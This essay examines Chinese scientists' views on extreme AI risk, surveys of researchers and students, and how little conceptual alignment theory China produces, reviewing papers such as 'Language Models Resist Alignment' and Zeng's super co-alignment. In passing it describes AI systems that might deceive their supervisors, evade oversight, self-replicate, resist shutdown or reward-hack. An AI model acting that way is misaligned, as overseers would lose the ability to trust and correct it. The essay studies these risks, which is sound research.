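*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a good reason to doubt that Chinese scientists talk about extreme risk mainly to please foreigners. Most of the remarks it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The essay also says that some experts may be motivated by vanity, wanting to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. That makes vanity a less likely motive for Huang, who has discussed the subject since 2015, than for Zheng, who gave it a single slide.

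The early speakers were not repeating an official line either. Zeng and Yao warned about extinction in 2023, while The Straits Times dates the first explicit mention of future loss of control in a Chinese AI safety framework to September 2024. Now that President Xi says AI should "always remain under human control", a scientist who says the same takes less risk, so the remark is weaker evidence of what that scientist believes.

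In April 2025 Zheng briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, at its second study session on AI. Singer and colleagues report that the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It is unclear from the summary whether Zheng raised loss of control, which he discussed publicly three months later.

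#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu also helped to build an institution. After Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups competed to become China's counterpart. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led a similar institute for the city of Beijing. The national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues reproduce a launch document that proposes agreed warning levels for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.

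An official from the state planning agency confirmed in July 2025 that CnAISDA had government support, but in June 2025 Singer and colleagues had found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, had begun with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

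Singer and colleagues believe the founders' concern is genuine, but that the government backed them largely because it wanted a role in international discussions. The association gave worried scientists a platform abroad and more influence at home, but at that stage it had created no jobs for theorists.

#### Research

Zhou has done the most to redirect research. His Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the most active safety groups in China, and in July 2025 it presented a set of projects called SafeWork. These include the risk framework written with Concordia AI, a method for checking AI-written code, and a model trained to reason about safety. The laboratory also tested 18 leading models for warning signs such as deception and self-replication. In March 2026 Zhou became chair of a new national working group on AI safety standards. Concordia AI reports that he used its first meeting to call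 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", although the standards body's priorities for the year are mostly practical matters such as agent safety and data protection.

Huang has called for investing as much in responding to AI's risks as in developing it, while doubting that this is realistic. BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Huang has speculated more freely than Zhou about superhuman AI but has redirected less research toward safety. How strongly a scientist talks about extreme risk is therefore a poor guide to what their institution studies.

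### Which of them have written theory

Three of these scientists have written something close to conceptual alignment theory. Huang co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, Zhou's laboratory produced the "Causal Ladder", and Zeng's research centre published an essay on red lines against existential risk. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng considers how an AI system that evolves by itself might learn to exploit human limitations to achieve its goals. He also wants researchers to move from preventing risks to planning how people and machines could live together.

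*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds Huang's paper confused in places and the Causal Ladder short on detail. It suggests that such ideas have not faced competitive debate like that on LessWrong. If so, this supports the ecosystem hypothesis, because a senior professor may never hear objections that forum users would quickly raise. One reader asked in response whether someone should create an Alignment Forum on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. But Huang and Zhou also run large institutes, so the flaws could instead come from a lack of time.

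In his transcript, Liang says that formal projects should take up no more than half of a DeepSeek employee's time, and that staff can spend the rest on whatever they like. He also says that research on step-by-step reasoning needed ideas far more than chips. If he is right, a DeepSeek researcher who was worried about loss of control could work on alignment theory on salary, without asking a donor for money. If none do, lack of interest is a more natural explanation than lack of money, though colleagues' expectations and the company's focus on AGI could also discourage them.

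Yao is the hardest case for the ecosystem hypothesis to explain. He believes the risk is real, has spent his career proving theorems, and has publicly called the lack of theoretical guarantees a problem. He also has a secure post, institutes to run and some of the best mathematics students in China. Yet he is known in this field for warnings, policy proposals and building institutions, not for alignment theory of his own, and neither the lack of a salary nor promotion rules can explain why.

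Yao's age might explain why he has not started a research programme in alignment theory. He was 78 in July 2025, when he and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, met Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. A scientist with that kind of access could reasonably decide that his time is better spent talking to officials than starting a new research programme. Hinton, too, has mainly given public warnings since he left Google in 2023, whereas Bengio has turned his own research towards safety. But age does not explain why Yao has not made alignment theory a speciality of his students, who could begin without a foundation or a forum.

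Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman and now an investor, said in September 2026 that the world was spending far too little on keeping AI under control. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* quotes him calling for more effort on "testing the reliability and security of models". He may doubt that theory would help. Scientists who fear the same catastrophe can disagree about whether theorising about it in advance is useful. The belief hypothesis, as usually stated, covers only how likely or urgent people think the catastrophe is, so it would leave out this disagreement.

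## What surveys show

A few dozen Chinese scientists sign statements and give speeches about extreme risk, but the belief hypothesis is mostly about the far larger number of ordinary researchers. Nobody appears to have published a survey of a random sample of AI researchers in China. The available evidence comes from international surveys that include some of them and from Chinese surveys of whoever chose to reply.

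### Authors at the leading conferences

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey. That October, the team emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of five major conferences or in a leading journal, and offered them $50 each to take part. Of those with working addresses, 15% replied, or 2,778 people.

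Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person answered one of three versions of the question, assigned at random.

| What might cause the catastrophe | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
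| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

The result for loss of control is a reason not to take the exact numbers too seriously. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none was inconsistent, but mentioning how the catastrophe might happen apparently doubled the typical answer.

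AI Impacts had also used two of the versions in 2022, and they produced the same medians that year. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from two of the conferences, and 20% responded (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The median probability they gave to human-level AI having an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 2%, compared with 5% when AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023.

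AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024, but the results had not come out by October 2025 (Grace 2025, *FAQ*). The 2023 answers predate the AI agents and mathematical breakthroughs that have since changed many forecasters' minds.

### Where the respondents studied

Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they took their first degree, but gave no estimate of risk for China alone. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 10% for those who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the belief hypothesis, and the result is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

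The difference may be smaller than it looks. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10%. If 51 people in a group of 100 answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it rises to 10% if three of the 51 switch to 10%. Grace and colleagues give no group sizes or significance test for this comparison. On their separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median was 5% in every region. But respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10% for North America.

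Researchers who studied in Asia also tend to expect advanced AI sooner. In the 2023 survey, their forecasts for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people were 11 years earlier than everyone else's. In the 2019 survey, their forecasts were 49% shorter than those of people who had studied in North America, but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues accounted for how they had framed the question. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which has separate figures for China, respondents who had studied there expected such machines in 28 years, and those who had studied in the United States expected them in 76.

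The Asian group includes researchers from India, Japan, South Korea and other countries, but a large share are probably from China. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that nearly half of the top researchers at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with about 5% in India. A more serious problem is that many of these people now work in the United States. A Peking University graduate who works at Stanford counts as Asian in this comparison, but has the same colleagues, forums and donors as other researchers there. Researchers who have stayed in China may think differently, and the sample excludes those who publish only in Chinese.

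The regional results also cover only likelihood and timing; Grace and colleagues report views on urgency only as worldwide figures. After reading a short summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. So most AI researchers anywhere could agree that alignment matters without working on it themselves.

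### An objection from a former president of the field's main society

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that people would build a machine that could outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

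Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She defends the surveys at greater length in her *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept it. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people with a strong interest in AI risk did not produce that figure.

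Critics also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to Western alignment theory, funded the survey. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents, to raise the response rate.

Most of Grace's points concern who answered the survey, but Dietterich mainly objected to the questions. He is partly right, because the results show how much the wording matters. The three extinction questions did not include the assumption he disliked, although respondents saw them after questions that did. His objection matters much less for a comparison between regions, because people from Asia and North America saw the same questions. If a slanted question raised everyone's answers by a similar amount, it would not change the difference between the regions.

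AI researchers seem less worried about existential risk when the question is more open. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a large survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, although more mentioned the control or alignment of advanced AI. Only 4% of the people contacted responded, according to Grace. The 3% result is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

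### Surveys made in China

Zeng Yi, who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction, has also co-written a survey about "strong AI", meaning AI that equals or surpasses people in every respect. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) is based on 1,032 valid responses collected between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. About 29% of the respondents, or some 300 people, were AI scholars or developers.

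Among all respondents, 68% said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% said people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. When respondents described the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Respondents who worked in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk.

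These figures cannot be compared directly with AI Impacts' medians. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, and someone could say yes whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. They also published the questionnaire openly and shared it through WeChat groups and their own contacts, who were probably more interested in AI ethics than most people. Still, the survey is good evidence that many educated people in China were familiar with the idea of extreme risk by 2021.

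In the same survey, the most popular single answer for when strong AI would arrive was 2050, though some readers have taken the survey as evidence that Chinese researchers expect it very late. Zeng and Sun thought their respondents' forecasts were somewhat later than foreign ones, but they based this on the 89% who chose any date at all, including the option "after 2120". A later article misread this figure and reported that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

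Two years later, Zeng's group ran a quick online survey about the 2023 pause letter. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) reports answers from 566 people. About 27% supported the pause, another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models, 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause would have no effect.

Among respondents who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause, but 81% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Both percentages are consistent with a group of 70 people (32 and 57 respondents), so the group was probably small. With 70 people, sampling error alone would be about 12 percentage points.

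Opposition to a pause is also poor evidence of what respondents believe. Some opponents did dismiss the risk, writing that AI could never exceed human imagination and that the fears were meaningless. Others thought a pause was unrealistic, or that development could continue under government regulation. Support for a safety framework is just as ambiguous, because *anquan* means both safety and security and could refer to data leaks.

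Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) reviewed the Chinese polls for Concordia AI in *The State of AI Safety in China*. They considered the polls to be of limited quality and found none with a fully representative sample. In the newest, a March 2024 poll by the state-backed news outlet *The Paper*, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it is unclear what they understood by loss of control.

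More recent polls have covered the public rather than researchers. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The essay warns that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same to an outsider. The best evidence from 2026 on researchers' views is still informal conversation, such as Graylin's with people from Chinese laboratories at the Shanghai conference.

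### Students at two universities

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited the students through each university's "Treehole", an online platform open only to current students, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. Nick Corvino later wrote the ChinaTalk essay about the lack of money for safety research.

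About 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Half thought AI would eventually be more intelligent than people, while a third did not. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race, and 64% rejected the idea. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

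American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them an almost identical question in 2023, so the students' last-place ranking is less significant than it sounds. The students also did not dismiss existential risk entirely. When they ranked the risks of AI, it received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

The 17% figure looks more distinctive, but it is hard to compare with the American figure, a YouGov poll in which 44% of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about a threat and reported the answers as agreement or disagreement, while YouGov asked adults in general to rate a likelihood. A fairer comparison would be with students at Stanford or MIT, who might be just as unworried.

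Students are an imperfect stand-in for AI researchers. Corvino and Li accepted students from any department and counted their answers equally, and few of the students can have studied the arguments in depth. But their beliefs matter to a field that depends on recruiting young people. Someone who was 20 in April 2024 could be starting a doctorate by now, and these two universities train many of the people who will lead Chinese AI research.

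If people must worry about AI to become theorists, the survey suggests that China has fewer candidates than its senior scientists' speeches might imply, but it does have some. In this sample alone, 178 students agreed that AI could threaten humanity. Very few people wrote the early Western theory, so even one in twenty of these students would be a useful start. However, agreeing with a statement in a survey that paid a few yuan takes much less commitment than giving up a normal career.

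Tsinghua students knew more about AI than Peking University students but were less likely to believe that it would surpass human intelligence. Yao has taught at Tsinghua for two decades, but his warnings do not seem to have made its students especially receptive to the idea.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The usual margin of error for a survey of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer. For 1,028 students and a share of one half, this is about three percentage points. If Corvino and Li repeatedly drew new random samples of this size, about 95% of their results would fall within three points of the true share.

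This calculation covers only random sampling error and assumes that every student was equally likely to respond. If students who worried about AI were half as likely to respond as the others, perhaps because they disliked giving their WeChat IDs to strangers, a survey result of 17% would mean that the true share of worried students was about 30%. If they were twice as likely to respond, because the subject interested them, the true share would be about 9%. Ten times as many responses would cut the margin of error to about one point but would not reduce this bias.

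Bias of this kind can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a survey of people who had come to hear about AI risk. Before the event began, their median answer to nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' 5%. The Harvard survey was more recent and worded slightly differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people are more likely to attend such events. Zeng and Sun's questionnaire was passed from contact to contact, which carries a similar risk of bias.

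AI Impacts' 2023 survey underrepresents researchers educated in Asia. Grace reports that people with a first degree from an Asian university were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. They gave higher estimates of the risk, so a balanced sample would have looked slightly more worried. Zhang and colleagues found a wider gap in 2019 when they tried to survey the 2016 respondents again. Of those who replied, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply.

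Translation can also change the question. Corvino and Li could not find a natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", so they used *qianyan rengong zhineng* (前沿人工智能), "frontier AI". The English term refers to AI that changes society profoundly, while the Chinese one suggests the best models available, which in April 2024 still made elementary mistakes. A student who was calm about those models could still reasonably be alarmed about what might follow.

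The effect of political caution is harder to assess. The students' answers were anonymous, but a WeChat ID can identify its owner, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that some students may have given the answers they thought safe. Such caution probably matters most for the answers on government regulation of AI, which 85% supported. Students had hardly any official position on extinction to repeat in April 2024, five months before loss of control first appeared in a national safety framework.

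### Famous and ordinary researchers

Only Zeng and Sun's survey allows even a rough comparison between eminent Chinese scientists and everyone else. It included 63 people with honours from China's main AI and computing societies or from BAAI, invited by those organisations. Of these, 72% said strong AI posed an existential risk, compared with 68% of all respondents. The margin of error for such a small group is about 11 points, so the two groups may not have differed at all. But most of the other respondents did not work in AI, and those who did were less concerned than the rest. The gap between eminent and other AI researchers could therefore be wider than four points.

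There are reasons to expect some gap. Senior scientists attend international meetings where extreme risk is on the agenda, while a junior engineer may never have had to think about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to be less familiar with the ideas and vocabulary of AI safety. Those who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to be safety researchers. Reading the arguments may worry people, or people who are already worried may seek them out. If reading the arguments does cause some of the worry, researchers in a country where few encounter them would worry less about extreme risk and also produce less alignment theory.

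The surveys do not show that Chinese researchers consider extinction from AI less likely than Western researchers do. The only regional estimates of that risk among researchers show equal or greater concern among people educated in Asia, and the forecasts show that they expect advanced AI sooner. The surveys also do not show that ordinary researchers in China share Yao's or Zeng's fears, because nobody has asked a representative group of them. There is least evidence about how urgent researchers in China consider alignment work, which may matter most for whether anyone writes theory. AI Impacts could fill part of the gap by reporting separate results in its fourth survey for respondents who work in China, including how valuable they think it is to work on alignment now.

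## How little conceptual alignment theory China produces

One premise of the argument for the ecosystem hypothesis is that China produces much less conceptual alignment theory than the West. People who discuss the question usually assume this, and nobody seems to have measured China's output directly. The nearest substitute is Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI, which has grown quickly.

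### What Concordia AI counts

In its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia found an average of 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following six. Its July 2026 report gives around 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes. The later figures cover single months, which can be unusually high or low, but output has clearly grown several-fold.

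The number of "key" research groups also rose, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, where senior people usually appear, on at least three safety papers. If Concordia kept that threshold, some groups will have passed it only because researchers now publish more.

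These totals are a poor measure of theory because of how Concordia selects papers. A paper needs a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and it must be about frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. Concordia adopted the second rule to keep the dataset clearly defined, and acknowledges that the rule excludes many safety papers about smaller models. It would also exclude a lot of theory. *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper on the shutdown problem, is not about any existing model, and neither is the 2021 proof that optimal policies tend to seek power. If Chinese researchers had written either paper, Concordia would probably have left it out.

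The 2024 classification has no category for theory either. Concordia sorted papers into alignment, robustness, systemic safety and three kinds of monitoring. Alignment, the largest category, covered any attempt to control how AI systems tend to behave, so Concordia would have put an essay on why a superintelligence might deceive people in the same category as new training methods. Most of the examples Concordia highlighted were methods, such as ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

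In the 2026 count of papers at three leading conferences, agent foundations made up about 1.2% of safety papers from all countries. At that rate, Concordia's database, which held more than 700 papers by November 2025, would include about eight theory papers. The 57 papers from April 2026 would include fewer than one on average, and about half the time a set that size would include none. Finding no theory in a month of Chinese papers is therefore weak evidence that China is unusual.

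### The Chinese work closest to theory

#### Peking University

The best-known Chinese contribution to the field of alignment is a survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), led by Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University. It proposes four objectives for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). It also divides alignment work into two parts. Forward alignment means training a system to have the right aims, including in situations unlike those it was trained on. Backward alignment means gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly.

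Theorists have found this survey useful, although surveys mostly organise other people's arguments. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) adopts its division of alignment into forward and backward halves and adds a second distinction, between learning values from observed human preferences and stating principles explicitly. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RICE and backward alignment in a proposal to keep a system's learned objective separate from the system itself, so that engineers can inspect and revise the objective.

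The same group's *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation, based on a theorem, for why alignment training is fragile. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pre-training), then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. Earlier experiments had found that a little further training, even on harmless data, could weaken what the model learned in the second stage.

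They treat the model as a way of compressing data. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because likely words get short codes and unlikely words get long ones. Training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. A model of limited size cannot capture every detail, so it achieves the best overall compression by prioritising the largest dataset.

Now suppose someone trains the aligned model on a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues prove that the model gets worse at compressing both the pre-training data and the alignment data, but at very different rates:

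rate of loss on alignment data ≈ k × rate of loss on pre-training data

Here k is the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the weaker spring stretches further. They call the effect "elasticity".

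Their experiments are consistent with this. When they trained aligned models further, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the models had returned to roughly their pre-training behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data. The proof describes an idealised model in which the datasets are independent, each follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and the new dataset is much smaller than the alignment dataset.

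"Resist" in the paper's title refers to a statistical tendency and does not imply that the model wants to protect its goals. The danger therefore differs from the one in *Corrigibility*, where a system has a reason to prevent people from changing it. But Ji and colleagues use mathematics to explain why alignment might fail, so their work at least partly counts as conceptual alignment theory. It won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, the leading conference on language processing. Chinese academics can evidently gain recognition for this kind of theory, at least when it comes with experiments on current models.

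#### Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Zeng Yi's recent work is closer to what Western theorists post on forums. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) discuss how to align systems far more intelligent than people. Developers now train models partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. This method stops working when people can no longer judge the answers. One proposed solution is for a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues reply that the stronger system might deceive its supervisor, and that a superintelligence might have no motive to remain a learner.

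They also object to imposing human values on AI from outside, because a system that follows rules without understanding the reasons for them can fail in situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. They propose that people keep the final say and use automated tools to find and correct misalignment, while the system develops its own motives to behave well. Those motives would come from a sense of self, an understanding of other minds, and empathy.

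Two of their arguments for this come from outside computer science. One draws on the evolution of morality in mammals, which they trace to care for offspring that gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. The other draws on Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty philosopher. Based on their reading of Wang, they argue that AI contains neither good nor evil before training and acquires both from human data. It would need real understanding to know good from evil, however, and they think current AI lacks this. They also expect human values to change as people and machines work out shared values.

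Zeng and colleagues recognise that a system could use its understanding of other minds to manipulate people, so they also keep human oversight. But that oversight would have to work on a system clever enough to evade it, which was the original problem. If both sides' values can change, a superintelligence could also reach agreement with people by changing what they want, and someone would need a way to distinguish this from moral progress.

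Whatever its weaknesses, this is clearly conceptual alignment theory, because it is about systems that do not exist yet, relies on argument, and proposes both a cause of misalignment and a remedy. Yang Yaodong co-wrote it, so the Peking University work and Zeng's have people in common.

#### The AI-45° Law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024) is the written version of Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, which holds that safety should keep pace with capability. Zhou is a co-author, and the first two authors, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice three months earlier. The paper's graph of safety against capability has two thresholds below the diagonal, where capability is ahead of safety. The red line stands for irreversible catastrophe and uses the IDAIS list of forbidden behaviours. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it would need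 much stricter safety checks.

The paper's "Causal Ladder" adapts three levels of causal reasoning from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the lowest level, a model learns human values from patterns in data. At the second, people can intervene by correcting the model's answers or changing its internal workings to see what happens. At the third, the model reasons about what would have happened if it had chosen differently and revises its decisions accordingly. Yang and colleagues place OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, at a basic stage of the third level.

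The law is hard to apply because a 45-degree line is meaningful only if both axes have comparable units, and there is no agreed unit of safety. Stretching one axis would change the angle without changing any model. The ladder's weakness is that the ability to reflect on its decisions, which would help a system with good aims correct its mistakes, could equally help a system with bad aims hide those aims. The paper is a useful way to organise research, but it contains much less argument about why AI might go wrong than Zeng's paper does.

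#### Other places to look

Earlier Chinese work includes Huang Tiejun's 2021 paper on AGI, Zeng's essay on red lines and CSAGI's project on ontological crises. That makes seven works or projects in all, one of them a survey. A thorough search would certainly find more, but a search for comparable Western work would find more than seven very quickly.

Alignment theory probably accounts for very little of the research bulletin from Andrew Yao's institute at Tsinghua. The Chinese-language bulletin for January to June 2026 (IIIS, 2026) devotes 32 pages to AI, including 13 on large models, 13 on robotics, three on AI safety and two on AI theory. "AI theory" normally means the mathematics of how systems learn. The institute certainly has theorists, since other parts of the bulletin cover cryptography and the theory of algorithms.

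### How the choice of count changes the answer

Counting forum posts favors the West almost by definition, since China has no equivalent of the Alignment Forum. An American theorist may also write ten posts about the kind of idea that a professor in Beijing would cover in one section of a paper. Forum posts by Chinese authors are not necessarily theory, either. For example, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), posted on LessWrong, announces a plan to find and repair faulty training tasks that teach models to cheat. CMLKevin and Sun, who founded one of the largest AI safety communities in China, estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction.

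Leaving forums out creates the opposite bias, because some of the most influential Western arguments first appeared there. A count of only conference papers would miss Armstrong's 2010 post on shutdown.

Counting only work in English underestimates how much conceptual alignment theory China produces. Huang's 2021 paper, for example, appeared in a Chinese engineering journal. In 2018 Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay in Chinese on the near and distant dangers of AI. He argued that the decisive danger would come from a machine able to reflect on its own rules and change them, a concern that many Western theorists share. A search of computer science papers is unlikely to find such essays. Computer scientists in China have good reason to publish in English, because the conferences that help them win promotion are in English, so an English-only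 count probably misses more philosophy than computer science.

Chinese policy journals also discuss extreme risk, but they focus mostly on how governments should respond. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes four expert commentaries in the journal *China Information Security* on China's 2024 safety framework. In one, researchers from a national laboratory call catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quote warnings from Hinton and the Venice statement. *AI Safety in China #20* mentions a scholar of international relations at Tongji University who argued that governments should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. Including such articles would greatly increase the amount of Chinese writing on extreme risk but add little on why an AI system might be misaligned.

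Discussion on WeChat and Zhihu is harder to assess. AI Frontiers reports that AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised Amodei's essay on the dangers of advanced AI a day after he published it. A summary like this shows that Chinese readers are interested, but it should not be counted as original theory. The comments on such articles may well contain original arguments, but researchers are unlikely to look for them there.

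A report on AI research in early 2026, covered in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), found that work from mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. Conceptual alignment theory has never been a popular topic in computer science, so some of the shortage may be common to every unpopular subject in Chinese AI research. A good comparison would check a few other small fields as well.

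#### The most influential arguments

Another indicator is which theoretical works other researchers rely on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews threat models, which are accounts of how people could lose control of AI. It names six main works, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Leonard Dung, Richard Ngo and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. None of these works had a lead author at a Chinese institution.

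These works contain the kind of argument that is hardest to find in China. Cotra argues that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably lead to a loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. Ngo and colleagues base their account on how modern deep learning works. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Readers can dispute specific steps in each of these arguments, whereas the AI-45° Law mostly offers categories.

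But six works are a very small sample. Even if Chinese researchers wrote a fifth of all threat models, six chosen at random would include none of theirs about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The six were also not chosen at random, because reviewers tend to find works that are in English and already cited, which favours researchers who started early and have well-connected readers.

### A fairer measure

A fairer count would classify works by their content, wherever they appeared. Two readers who did not know the authors' countries could ask three questions about each work:

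1. Is it about the misalignment of AI in general, or of AI more capable than today's?
2. Does it rely mainly on argument or mathematics, rather than on training or testing models?
3. Does it explain why misalignment would happen, or what would prevent it?

A work would count as conceptual alignment theory if the answer to all three questions was yes. The readers would search journals, conferences and informal platforms in both languages. To avoid counting every passing comment, they could include a post only if someone else had later built on it, though this would still favour places with an active forum. They would list surveys and translations separately, and divide credit for joint work by where the authors were employed.

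The results should include both totals and shares. Suppose one country produces 30 theoretical works and 1,000 safety papers, while another produces 10 and 300. The first has three times as much theory, but the ratio of theory to safety papers is about 3% in both. The ratio is the better measure of whether the second country's safety researchers avoid theory, but the total matters for whether they have enough colleagues to argue with.

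#### Twenty-nine papers

Three issues of Concordia AI's newsletter provide a small sample to try the questions on. The issue for January to March 2025 describes seven technical papers, *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) lists ten from that spring, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) lists twelve from early 2026. Of these 29 papers, only *Redefining Superalignment* clearly meets all three conditions, judging by their titles and Concordia's descriptions. It appears to be an earlier version of Zeng's paper on co-alignment.

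Two other papers come close to conceptual alignment theory because they address one of its problems, but their main evidence is experimental. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu studied how people could supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot judge. They proposed that a person might still be able to judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique. In their experiments, judging critiques was often easier and more accurate for people than judging the answer directly, though current models were poor at criticising their own work in this way. A team at Alibaba found that a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model learn to supervise.

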